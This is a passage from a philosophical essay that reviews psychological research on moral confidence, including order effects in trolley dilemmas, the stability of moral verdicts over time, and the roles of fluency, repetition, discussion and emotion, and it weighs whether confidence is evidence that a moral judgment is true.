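In the earlier example, the white residents of a town think it wrong for people of different races to marry. Suppose a thousand of them consider the question. The pool they draw on contains sermons, remarks by parents, the awkwardness they felt when they once saw a mixed couple, and the knowledge that no one they respect has ever married that way. It also contains a few things on the other side, such as a general belief that adults may marry whom they like. If 75 per cent of the pool is against such marriages, about 929 of the thousand will condemn them, 445 with great confidence. About 71 will see nothing wrong, nearly all of them hesitantly.

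Suppose a philosopher visits the town and, following Rawls, leaves out the hesitant judgments before looking for principles that fit the rest. At the start, 7 per cent of the judgments were correct. Of the 446 that remain, only one is. The confidence test was meant to remove mistakes, but it removed almost all the dissent. Rawls's other tests might exclude some of the 445 mistaken judgments, but the confidence test caused this drop in accuracy.

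If the pool of considerations changes, so does people's confidence. Mixed couples might move in and the sermons might stop, so that within two generations perhaps 75 per cent of the considerations that come to mind favour letting people marry as they please. The townspeople's grandchildren would then be as confident that mixed marriages are permissible as their grandparents were that such marriages are wrong. The grandchildren would be right, but their confidence would have come about in the same way as their grandparents' did.

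The model fits some dissenters badly. The best-remembered opponents of slavery were not at all hesitant. Koriat's assumption that everyone draws on the same pool of considerations is only roughly true, and is less accurate for social beliefs than for judgments about lines. Koriat and Adiv found that a person's confidence in a belief depended more on whether it was the answer that person usually gave (a difference of 16.5 points) than on whether most other people gave it (6.2 points). Someone who belongs to a small religious sect, or who has lived with the people the majority looks down on, may have a different stock of considerations that nearly all point the other way, and so can be certain even when alone in their view.

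A confident dissenter is more informative than another confident member of the majority, because the dissenter has probably drawn on something the majority hasn't considered. This could be first-hand knowledge of an injustice or the teachings of a cult. The dissenter will be equally sure in either case, so it makes sense to ask what the confidence is based on.

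## Confidence and the stability of moral judgments

On Koriat's account, a person who is sure of an answer would probably reach it again from a fresh set of considerations. People should then at least be able to tell from their confidence which of their judgments will last. Researchers can test this by asking the same question twice, or by changing something that shouldn't matter, most often the order of the cases. An order effect occurs when people judge a case differently depending on what they read just before it.

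### Knowing which answers will shift

Philosophers who distrust intuitions have argued that order effects and similar influences are common, and that people can't tell in advance which of their intuitions are vulnerable to them. In *On intuitional stability*, Wright (2010) challenged the second claim with two studies.

In the first study, students read four stories about knowledge, in varying orders. They said whether the main character knew something and how confident they were in their answer. Two of the stories had clear answers. In one, a chemistry professor has just read in a leading journal that two floor cleaners form a poisonous gas, so the professor knows that they do. In the other, Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, but he is right only half the time, so he doesn't know how it will land.

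The other two stories were harder. Suzy sees a barn from her car and believes it is a barn, but a film crew has filled the area with fake barn fronts, and she happens to be looking at the only real barn. In the last story, a falling rock has rewired Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he doesn't know this. He comes to believe it is 71 degrees in his room, and he is right. Philosophers call this the Truetemp case, after the main character in the original version.

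The students' answers about Charles depended on what they had read just before. Of those who had read about Dave's coin, 55 per cent said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read about the chemist and 26 per cent of those who had read about Suzy's barn. Many other answers stayed the same, and the students were less confident about the ones that shifted. Wright also considers how strongly people hold a belief, and proposes that people can use their awareness of which intuitions are stable to decide which ones deserve weight.

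None of these four stories is about morality. Moral problems appeared only in the second study, where each student read nine stories in three sets of three, some about knowledge and others about right and wrong. Truetemp was again one of the cases where answers changed depending on which story came before it. After the coin story, 84 per cent said that the main character knew the temperature, compared with 57 per cent after a story about a woman who sees an apple on her kitchen counter.

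But the Truetemp effect may not be real. Stacey Swain and colleagues first reported it in 2008, and for years it was a standard example of an unstable intuition. In 2023 researchers published three new experiments with far larger samples. In the first, 1,626 people rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. The average was 3.61 when they read his story alone, 3.47 after the chemist's story and 3.53 after the coin story. In the third, 555 people read a version very close to the original, and order again made no clear difference.

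The second experiment, with 740 people, gave a more mixed result. After reading about the chemist, 41 per cent said that Charles knew, and after reading about the coin, 57 per cent did, almost exactly as Wright found. But the barn story, which had gone with the lowest figure in Wright's study, raised the share from 39 per cent to 52. The researchers are inclined to attribute these differences to chance, since their other two experiments and three earlier attempts to reproduce the effect had found little effect.

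If answers about Charles don't really depend on order, the students' low confidence about him was not a sign that their answers were unstable. They may have been unsure because the story is so odd. The new experiments left out Wright's question about confidence, so they can't show whether the people who were unsure about Charles were also the ones whose answers changed with the order. Wright's finding may still hold for other cases, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed in 2010, and it is weakest for ethics.

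### The feeling of rightness

Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognition in moral decisions*, studied only moral dilemmas. In two studies, they asked people for a quick, intuitive answer and then for their feeling of rightness, the sense on first reaching an answer that it is correct. People then had extra time to rethink and could change their answer. Those whose first answer felt right tended to keep it, and the feeling also predicted how long people spent rethinking.

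A kind of confidence predicts whether people will keep a moral judgment when they reconsider it, at least if they do so immediately. But the feeling seems to produce some of the stability it predicts. A man who is sure he locked the front door doesn't go back to check, so he keeps believing it whether or not the door is locked. Similarly, a person who feels certain about a dilemma may keep the same answer mainly because they spent little time looking for flaws in it. To learn whether confident judgments withstand scrutiny, researchers would have to make confident and hesitant people scrutinise their answers equally hard.

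Vega and colleagues also compared utilitarian answers, which favour sacrificing one person to save more, with deontological ones, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Neither type consistently felt more right, but extreme judgments of both types came faster and felt more right than moderate ones. Someone who finds pushing the man in the footbridge case monstrous and someone who finds it plainly required can therefore both feel strongly that they are right, though at least one of them is mistaken.

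The link between confidence and extreme answers also makes stability harder to measure. Suppose two equally confident people rate an act on a seven-point scale of wrongness, one giving it a 7 and the other a 5. If both ratings fall by two points over the following week, the first person still calls the act wrong, but the second now calls it right. The first person's verdict looks more stable only because it started further from the middle of the scale.

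### Philosophers with settled opinions

Professional philosophers have had more time than most people to settle their views on trolley cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read about a person who diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto one. Each also read about either pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping someone into its path through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

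| Act | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping someone through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Diverting the boxcar with a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated flipping the switch as mildly good when they read about it first and very slightly bad when they read about it second. The order also affected whether they saw a moral difference between the cases. The share who gave the switch and the push the same rating was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push came first.

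Judgments of the push changed little by comparison. Wiegmann, Okan and Jonas Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that this is a general pattern. In their view, order affects only judgments of acts people normally accept, and only when people have just considered an act they reject. A person who has just condemned the push finds it harder to approve of the switch, but approving of the switch first does little to make the push seem more acceptable.

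Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Of those who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The other philosophers shifted less, from 42 to 52 per cent, though the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on these questions and 20 per cent claimed expertise, but neither group was less affected by the order of the cases.

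*Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, an earlier draft by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, gives figures for those who claimed both. Of the 34 who saw the switch first, 35 per cent rated the cases equally, compared with 49 per cent of the 39 who saw it second. The shift was 14 percentage points, compared with 16 for the remaining philosophers. The groups are so small that the true shift could be as large as 35 points, or there could be none.

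Reflection didn't reduce the effect of the order of the cases either. The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. Fewer of them rated the two cases equally (39 per cent against 54), so thinking longer did change their answers.

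A change of wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving some of the people threatened by a disaster for certain and taking a gamble that would save either all or none. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the text gave the number who would "die", but 32 per cent chose it when the text gave the number who would "be saved", although the options were the same. The gap was 44 points among philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion on this type of problem, and 50 among the rest.

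These results and Wright's could both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Wright found that people's judgments shift more on the cases they are less confident about. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers who think their opinions are stable shift as much as those who don't. A person may know which of her own judgments are less stable without knowing whether her judgments are more stable than other people's. The philosophers also reported how stable their opinions were, not how confident they felt about each verdict, so confidence ratings might have identified those whose judgments shifted.

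Rini, responding to an earlier study by the same researchers, finds it strange that the philosophers shifted. If someone asked Peter Singer at a conference whether we should save a drowning child, he would repeat the answer he has given for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley cases should likewise remember what they think. Rini suggests that the ones who shifted may never have formed an opinion or may know that their reactions vary. This would not threaten philosophy as long as they didn't also rely on those reactions in their work.

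Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about familiarity and stable opinions partly to meet this objection. Rini doubts that the questions succeeded, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. She proposes testing philosophers who use a particular intuition in their work and believe it to be stable, which would be a better test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson would have changed her verdicts with the order of the cases, but they have yet to find a level of expertise that protects people from this effect.

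Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object to drawing sceptical conclusions from order effects. They point out that most experiments collect a verdict after each case, so people may learn something from the first case before they judge the second. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice for the first time that the switch also kills a person who was in no danger, and it is sensible to change one's verdict for that reason. They add that order also affects memory, perception and testimony, and we still rely on those.

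Both points are fair, but the first fits beginners better than ethicists, who have long known that flipping the switch kills someone. The second shows that the existence of an order effect proves little by itself, so it matters how large and how common such effects are. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across both situations and demographic groups. Trolley cases are among the clearest exceptions, but they aren't the only ones. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports order effects in pairs of similar civil and criminal cases based on real or plausible disputes. Most of the participants were laypeople, as jurors are.

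### The same dilemmas a week later

Asking people the same question again after a delay avoids the worry that an earlier case has taught them something, although it gives them time to think. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, most of them British, six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to prevent several others. The participants rated each act from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again in the same order, but with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. After another week, 241 of them completed a third round.

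The correlation between ratings in the first two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. About half of all ratings changed, often by only a point or so. More seriously, 14 per cent crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The table shows how often this happened in each dilemma.

| What the agent could do | Reversed between rounds 1 and 2 | Reversed between rounds 2 and 3 |
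|---|---|---|
| Redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one | 20% | 16% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 16% | 17% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 16% | 15% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the group | 12% | 10% |
| Push a large man off a footbridge to save five people | 10% | 7% |
| Cut a patient's artery so that five others can have the organs | 8% | 6% |

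Verdicts on the push dilemma were again fairly stable, while verdicts on the gas dilemma, which works much like the switch, were the least stable in the first two rounds. The reversals averaged about three and a half points on the seven-point scale, so most were not just small shifts across the midpoint. Fifty-four per cent of participants reversed at least one verdict in the second round, usually on only one or two dilemmas.

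A reversal would not be worrying if the person had found a good reason to change their mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this and found few. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals. A change based on a reason should also last, but people who reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it between the second and third.

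Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about moral dilemmas were about as stable as people's answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values, despite expecting them to be less stable. This may count against the concern that dilemmas are too hard to be typical of moral judgments.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't ask participants how confident they were, so their study doesn't show whether confident people reversed their verdicts less often. They did check whether people had become surer by the second round, which should have pushed ratings towards the ends of the scale. They found no sign of this, as less than half (45 per cent) of the ratings that changed while staying on the same side became more extreme. But they admit that an extreme rating is not always a confident one, and they recommend asking about confidence directly. With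 a question about confidence after each dilemma, the study would have been the best available test of whether moral confidence predicts stability over time.

### Wrong once or wrong every time

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who reverses a moral judgment without reason to two equally competent people who disagree. Here the same person made both judgments, so neither can be dismissed as coming from a worse judge. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that a process that produces incompatible intuitions for no good reason can't be reliable.

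That conclusion is too strong for a reversal rate of 14 per cent. If everyone who reversed was wrong once and everyone else was right both times, only 7 per cent of the answers were wrong, and many people would be happy to be right about ethics 93 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes, since, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard.

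The trouble is that the same reversal rate fits a far worse record. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that everyone has the same probability *p* of getting it right each time, and that the two attempts are independent. A person reverses by being right and then wrong, or wrong and then right, so:

> share who reverse = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a reversal rate of 14 per cent, this equation has two solutions, so people could be right about 92 per cent or about 8 per cent of the time. We could not tell which from their answers.

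When people answer a yes-or-no question twice, discarding the verdicts of those who change their answer improves accuracy only if the stable verdicts are right more than half the time. Suppose 20 out of 100 people change their answer. Each of those 20 is right once and wrong once. If 60 of the other 80 are right both times, dropping the 20 raises the share of correct answers from 70 to 75 per cent. If only 20 of the other 80 are right both times, dropping the 20 lowers it from 30 to 25 per cent.

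Confidence is useful here mainly because people can seldom retest their own judgments without remembering their first answer. If hesitant verdicts are more likely to flip, as Wright's and Vega's results suggest, hesitation is an easily noticed warning that a verdict may be little better than chance. Someone who feels unsure about the switch therefore has a good reason not to rest a moral theory on that verdict, whichever way they lean today. Feeling sure about the push avoids this objection, but the verdict may still be open to others.

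Most residents of the segregated town would also pass a test of stability. In the version of Koriat's model used earlier, 929 of every thousand residents condemn marriages between people of different races. If all thousand considered the question again a week later and drew a fresh set of considerations from the same pool, about 13 per cent would change their answer, almost the same rate as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. If a philosopher then discarded everyone who had changed their answer, about 869 people would remain, and 864 of them would have been wrong both times.

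## Familiarity, ease and emotion as sources of confidence

A moral verdict can come to mind at once because nearly everything a person knows about the case supports it, or because they have heard it many times. On Koriat's account, people judge how sure to be partly from how long they took to answer and how much conflict they felt, and a quick answer feels much the same whichever the reason for its speed. Sidgwick warned that familiarity and strong sentiment can both make an opinion look self-evident. If he was right, people may often be confident of moral judgments for reasons that have little to do with truth.

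To show that something makes people confident, researchers have to vary it and see whether confidence changes. A correlation between being upset about a case and being sure about it could mean that being upset makes people sure, or that clear cases make people both upset and sure. Several of the best experiments on moral judgment varied ease or repetition, but they measured how wrong people thought an act was rather than how confident they were.

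### Confidence as a sense of ease

Cecchini gives a detailed account of how ease could produce moral confidence in *Moral intuition, strength, and metacognition* (2023) and in a dissertation, *Sensitive to Reasons* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Something of moral significance, such as the sight of two people torturing a cat, sets off fast, automatic thinking that produces a verdict.
2. The mind also keeps track of how easily this thinking goes. Psychologists call the ease *fluency*.
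3. The more fluent the thinking, the more confident the person feels.
4. Above a certain level of confidence, the person experiences the verdict as an intuition. Below it, the verdict feels like a guess.

Cecchini concludes that the strength of a moral intuition is just this confidence. On this account, people stop to think about some verdicts and not others because a verdict that was hard to reach feels as if it needs more work.

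In one of Cecchini's examples, Daniel and Mary both say it is wrong to divert a trolley from five people onto one. Daniel has little experience of such problems and struggles for an answer. He remembers that a teacher at his high school thought it wrong, and gives that answer without much conviction. Mary is a committed Kantian who knows these cases well, and the answer comes to her at once. On Cecchini's account, Daniel has made a guess and Mary has an intuition. But the account gives no reason to think Mary is more likely to be right. The answer comes easily to her because she is a Kantian, and a utilitarian who knew the cases equally well would reach the opposite answer just as easily.

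People can also have a strong intuition and still be confident that it is false, which seems to show that strength and confidence are different. Cecchini replies by separating the confidence people reach by reflection from a feeling that arises automatically. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Someone who has worked this out is certain of it, yet "10 cents" comes to mind so easily that it still feels somewhat right.

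Cecchini identifies the strength of an intuition with the automatic feeling that Vega and colleagues measured as the feeling of rightness. Subjective confidence, which people report after thinking, can differ from that feeling. So even if ease fully explained the feeling, it would explain subjective confidence only to the extent that people rely on the feeling when they report how sure they are.

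Cecchini suggests that moral verdicts come easily when a case is a clear example of some moral concept, when the person has encountered the case often, or when an emotion draws attention to what matters in it. Familiarity and emotion can work against each other. Someone who reads 500 times about a surgeon killing one patient for his organs may feel less and less for the victim, yet be surer than ever that the surgeon acts wrongly.

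People feel surer of their answers to moral dilemmas when they answer quickly, which is part of the evidence for this account. But this is only a correlation. Easy cases would produce quick, confident answers even if people took no notice of their own speed.

### Repetition and readability

Printing a moral case more legibly makes it easier to judge without changing its content. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, gave people descriptions of moral violations in fonts that were easy or difficult to read. People rated a violation as less wrong when its description was easier to read than earlier descriptions had led them to expect.

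Repetition has a similar effect. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, in which people judged a misdeed less severely after encountering the same description of it several times. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, while the participants went about their daily lives. After 15 days, people rated the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than new ones.

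These experiments manipulated ease and repetition, and they show that both can change moral judgments without adding any reason to change them. But they measured how severe people's judgments were, not how confident people were in them. A person who moves from "very wrong" to "fairly wrong" may be more confident in the new rating, less confident, or as confident as before.

Pillai and colleagues also found that repeated headlines seemed more true, so repetition may have made readers more confident that the company had harmed the animals. But a reader can become surer that this happened while coming to think it less bad. To test whether repetition makes people confident of a moral claim, researchers would have to repeat the claim itself, for instance that it is wrong to test cosmetics on animals, and then ask people how sure they are of it.

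It would also be a mistake to infer repetition's effect on confidence from its effect on severity, because two reasonable inferences give opposite predictions. If Cecchini is right, repetition makes a verdict come more easily and should therefore raise confidence. But repetition also makes ratings of wrongdoing less extreme, and people tend to be more confident of extreme judgments than of moderate ones, so one could equally predict that it lowers confidence. Heinzelmann and Tran, in *Extremists are more confident*, found this link between extremity and confidence among American online workers, German teenagers, members of the public at a conference on genome editing, and students. Among the students, each step away from the middle of a six-point moral scale was associated with about 14 more points of confidence out of 100.

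Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue in a review that ease generally makes people evaluate things more favourably, but that the effect depends on what they expected and on what they take the ease to mean. This fits the results of Laham and colleagues, who found an effect only when the ease was unexpected. It also suggests another explanation for those results, which is that people may have felt slightly better about whatever was easy to read, including a description of somebody's misdeed, without becoming more confident.

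### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Reading in a foreign language is harder, so researchers can use it to vary ease and ask people directly about their confidence. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) recruited Americans who had grown up speaking only English and were fluent in Spanish, and randomly assigned them to read moral dilemmas in one of the two languages. Participants gave their first answer, rated on a seven-point scale how certain they had felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider.

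In the first study, with 150 people, the feeling of rightness was 0.37 points lower in Spanish. People using Spanish also took longer, reversed their first answers more often, and were less confident of their final ones (5.28 against 5.66). They were not noticeably more or less likely to choose the sacrifice that would save more lives. This pattern is what one would expect if ease contributes to confidence.

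The second study, with 121 people and different dilemmas, weakens that conclusion. People took about 32 seconds to decide in Spanish and 20 in English, so Spanish was clearly harder. But the feeling of rightness averaged 5.34 in Spanish and 5.48 in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues point out that the people who answered in Spanish rated their own Spanish higher than the English group rated theirs. People had to pass a reading test in their assigned language to continue, which may have removed weaker speakers from the Spanish group and undone some of the benefit of random assignment. The scenarios were also repetitive, and growing familiarity may have made everyone more confident.

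Testing people in a foreign language does not isolate the effect of ease, either, because foreign words often carry less emotion. In the first study, half the dilemmas involved direct physical violence, such as smothering a child, and half did not. If people were less sure in Spanish because they felt less emotion, their certainty should have fallen further on the violent dilemmas, which are more emotional. It fell by about the same amount on both kinds, which slightly favours ease as the explanation.

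Hu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Geipel and colleagues that measured both severity and confidence. People using a foreign language judged acts such as consensual incest less harshly and were much less confident in their judgments. Severity and confidence fell together here, whereas on Cecchini's account repetition should lower severity and raise confidence, so researchers have to ask about confidence directly rather than infer it from severity.

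### How discussion changes confidence

Many philosophers think people should become less confident in a belief when they find that someone equally competent disagrees. Others think they may remain as confident as before. In *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments* (2021), Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran studied what people actually do. They surveyed 17 German teenagers before and after a weekend workshop on the ethics of genetic technologies, which included expert talks, reading and group discussion. For comparison, they surveyed 16 others who spent a weekend learning about project management.

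Heinzelmann and Tran later ran a more controlled experiment with 48 students. Each student rated 18 moral claims about genetic technologies and then discussed nine of them, picked at random, in anonymous online chats with one partner at a time. The table gives average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who rated what | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics workshop, moral claims | 71.1 | 80.1 |
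| Ethics workshop, all factual claims | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Ethics workshop, factual claims they got wrong | 42.6 | 68.5 |
| Project management workshop, moral claims | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Project management workshop, factual claims | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| Students, moral claims they discussed | 75.5 | 81.9 |
| Students, moral claims they did not discuss | 76.0 | 77.7 |

The teenagers chose their own workshops, so those who went to the ethics weekend may already have been more likely than the rest to gain confidence. The student experiment avoids this problem because each student was randomly assigned claims to discuss. Confidence rose clearly only on those claims, which is good evidence that discussing a moral claim makes people surer of their view of it.

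Heinzelmann and Tran's study is much weaker evidence about disagreement. The students saw each other's ratings before they talked, and some pairs must have disagreed, but Heinzelmann and Tran do not compare those pairs with pairs that agreed. Opinions on the discussed claims also moved closer together, so some students may have grown more confident because they ended up agreeing. The workshop study has the same limitation. Heinzelmann and colleagues cite older experiments in which people became less sure of a visual judgment when they received conflicting evidence, and less sure of an opinion when someone they considered similar to themselves seemed to disagree. Chen and colleagues found that people often lost confidence when they learned they were in a minority.

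Both sets of findings could be right. Someone who just learns that others disagree gains only a reason for doubt. Someone who talks to the others has to explain their own view, and after they have done so a few times, its reasons will come to mind more easily. They may also hear good arguments. The student experiment can't separate the effect of rehearsal from that of better reasons, and only better reasons would justify the extra confidence.

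The teenagers' factual beliefs offer a rare chance to compare confidence with the right answers. After the workshop, their confidence was 22 points higher on factual claims overall and 26 points higher on the claims they got wrong. They had been about nine points less sure of their wrong answers than of their answers in general, and that gap shrank to about five points. The workshop corrected some false beliefs, but it seems to have made confidence a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. The comparison rests on only 45 pairs of wrong answers, so the change in the gap may be due to chance.

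The teenagers' moral views also became more extreme, with the share of answers at either end of the scale rising from 19 to 26 per cent. Exploratory analyses by Heinzelmann and colleagues suggested that becoming more extreme made people more confident, rather than the other way round. But they measured both at the same time after the workshop, so it is still unclear which caused which. Extreme views and confidence might also go together without the confidence being misplaced. A person with no opinion may tick the middle of the scale, and a person with an extreme view may have had to defend it against stronger opposition. Heinzelmann and Tran suggest both explanations, though they have no direct evidence that extreme views rest on better grounds.

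### Strong feelings

People who see an issue as a matter of fundamental right and wrong are usually more confident about it, and they often feel strongly about it too. The evidence on whether the feeling makes them confident is mostly correlational, and some of it suggests that it does not.

In a brain-imaging study by Cao at the University of Chicago, people looked at pairs of photographs of protesters with different political causes and quickly chose the group they supported more. Brain regions involved in emotion were more active when people had reported greater moral conviction about the causes in an earlier survey. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists link low self awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues* describes a task the same people did before the scan, in which they judged which of two images contained more dots and rated their confidence in each answer. The brain's response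 to moralised issues was stronger in people whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right about the dots.

This research suggests, but doesn't establish, the worrying possibility that the people who react most strongly to moral issues are also the people whose confidence deserves least trust. The dot task measures how well people can tell when they are right about dots, and someone might be bad at that but good at noticing their own moral mistakes. Moral conviction also differs from confidence. Since nobody varied either conviction or insight, the two could be connected through some other trait, such as a general habit of answering quickly and moving on.

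Osorio and Reyes Muñoz (2023), in *Decision Making in Moral Judgment Context is Modulated by Individual Metacognition*, looked for a similar connection in 76 people. They gave each person 24 hypothetical situations and scored how consistently they took the utilitarian or the deontological side, treating high consistency as a sign of radical moral views. In a separate session, they measured how well each person could monitor their own thinking. The two scores were correlated. Again, the correlation doesn't establish a cause, and consistency is an imperfect sign of radicalism, because someone who never departs from a principle may be a fanatic or may have thought the principle through carefully.

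Experiments that do manipulate emotion have mostly measured how severely people judge an act. In one that Cecchini describes, researchers hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust, and these people condemned wrongdoing more harshly. In another, researchers used a foul-smelling spray. Cecchini notes that later reviews found such effects weak and limited to certain groups of people. Even a large effect would have shown only that disgust makes acts seem worse, not that it makes people surer the acts are wrong.

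Studies comparing confidence in more and less emotional cases have produced conflicting results. Cecchini reports that Zamzow and Nichols found people more confident in condemning a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs than in condemning a bystander who pulls a lever to divert a trolley. Cecchini thinks people probably feel more for the surgeon's victim. In the first study by Hu and colleagues, however, people were less confident about the violent dilemmas than about the others, by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Perhaps emotion raises confidence when it agrees with a person's other thoughts about a case, as it does for most people judging the surgeon, and lowers it when it conflicts with them. That would fit Koriat's account, but the dilemmas differ in so many other ways that neither comparison isolates the effect of emotion.

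Cecchini argues that emotional intensity and confidence are different. Anger is about what somebody did, whereas confidence is about one's own judgment of it. People can be very sure that benevolence is a virtue without feeling much. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon found strong intuitions about clear breaches of rules even when the cases had little emotional force. Guy Kahane and colleagues scanned people's brains as they made immediate moral judgments and did not find that the judgments went with activity in areas usually associated with emotion. Cecchini also cites studies in which people who generally trust their intuitions condemned harm more harshly, while emotional intensity alone did not predict harshness. That evidence is less helpful because it concerns harshness rather than confidence.

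*Confidence in Moral Decision-Making* (Schooler, Okhan and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which people rated their confidence after each moral choice they made. In one, 240 people made hypothetical choices between options that brought them different amounts of money and caused different amounts of physical harm, either to themselves or to someone else. In another, 369 people made choices with real money at stake, for themselves and for others. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate how much each person valued each option, and found that people were more confident when the two values were further apart.

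On this evidence, confidence partly reflects how clearly a person prefers one option by their own standards. A man who cares nothing for strangers will find it easy to choose a large profit at a stranger's expense, and he may be very confident in that choice. The participants' confidence, however, responded to a consideration that most people would call morally relevant. When they made the more blameworthy choice and profited by harming someone innocent, extra profit raised their confidence less than it otherwise did, and extra harm lowered it more. The researchers estimated the values rather than controlling them, and participants rated their confidence in what they had chosen to do, which may differ from confidence that an act is right or wrong.

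### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that the causes of a belief give no reason to think it true. One can make a similar argument about confidence:

1. How confident people are of a moral judgment depends on how easily it comes to them and how strongly they feel about it.
2. False moral judgments come as easily as true ones, and with as much feeling.
3. So people are confident of false moral judgments as often as of true ones.
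4. So confidence is not evidence that a moral judgment is true.

The argument works only if nothing else that affects confidence favours the truth, and the evidence falls far short of showing that. The experiments that varied something other than the moral question found effects on confidence of very different sizes. Discussion raised students' confidence by about six points out of 100. Using a foreign language lowered confidence a great deal in the experiment by Geipel and colleagues and by about a third of a point out of seven in the first study by Hu and colleagues, but had no clear effect in their second. None of these experiments isolated ease or familiarity from everything else that changed. It is reasonable to believe that ease contributes to moral confidence, partly because fluency affects confidence in so many other tasks. The claim that strong feeling contributes has less support.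 People can also become confident by noticing good reasons. In Koriat's quiz, someone who knew that Canberra was the capital of Australia was confident because they knew the answer.

The claim that false moral judgments come just as easily as true ones is even harder to test, because there is no agreed list of which judgments are true. It is clearly correct about some causes of ease, since a slogan is no truer for being printed in a clear typeface or having hung on the classroom wall. But such causes needn't make confidence worthless. In the earlier invented example, repetition only lowered the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 1.33. Confidence would lose all connection with truth only if these influences overwhelmed all the others.

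Cecchini reports that Rini objects to debunking arguments in general because they depend on normative assumptions that someone could try to debunk in turn. A critic who says that ease has nothing to do with moral truth must rely on some view about what moral truth depends on, and may be confident of that view merely because it is familiar. The objection has some force against sweeping versions of the argument but very little against the point about typefaces, since no one in a moral dispute thinks that an act is better because its description is easier to read.

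So the argument does not show that confidence tracks familiarity and feeling *instead of* accuracy. It is more convincing about particular cases. Suppose a woman realises that she is sure eating horses is wrong mainly because everyone at home always said so. Hearing the opposite view just as often would have made her equally sure of that, so she should give her confidence less weight, though whether eating horses is wrong remains an open question.

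### Ease that comes from skill

A defender of confidence can accept that it comes from ease but argue that ease is related to truth. Most adults know at once that seven eights are fifty-six because they practised the answer and a teacher corrected their mistakes. Ease is a very good sign of truth in this case. Similarly, a person who has spent years dealing fairly with others might recognise an injustice without having to work it out.

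Skill can make moral judgment easy, and Cecchini's account allows for this. A clear example of cruelty is easy to judge partly because the person understands what cruelty is. But familiarity without correction can produce the same ease. A child who had only ever heard that seven eights are fifty-four would say so as promptly as one who had learned the right answer. Cecchini argues that the quality of someone's experience matters as much as its quantity. The man from the segregated town has had a great deal of practice at condemning mixed marriages, but he has had no one to tell him that he is wrong.

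In the bat-and-ball problem, ease can mislead even people who are good at arithmetic. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) point out that people who give the right answer have usually thought of "10 cents" first and rejected it. They know about both answers, and they know they have avoided a trap. People who stop at 10 cents may feel sure too, but those who rejected it have a better reason to, because their confidence doesn't depend on how easily the answer came.

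Something similar should hold in ethics. A woman who thinks the push in the footbridge case is wrong, has felt the attraction of saving five lives, and can say why it doesn't persuade her is in a better position than someone who has never considered the other side. But the footbridge case differs from the arithmetic problem, where anyone can add $1.05 and 5 cents and confirm that the tempting answer, "10 cents", is wrong. A utilitarian will say that the woman's horror at pushing someone has misled her even though she considered the other side, and both of them can describe in detail the mistake they believe they have avoided.

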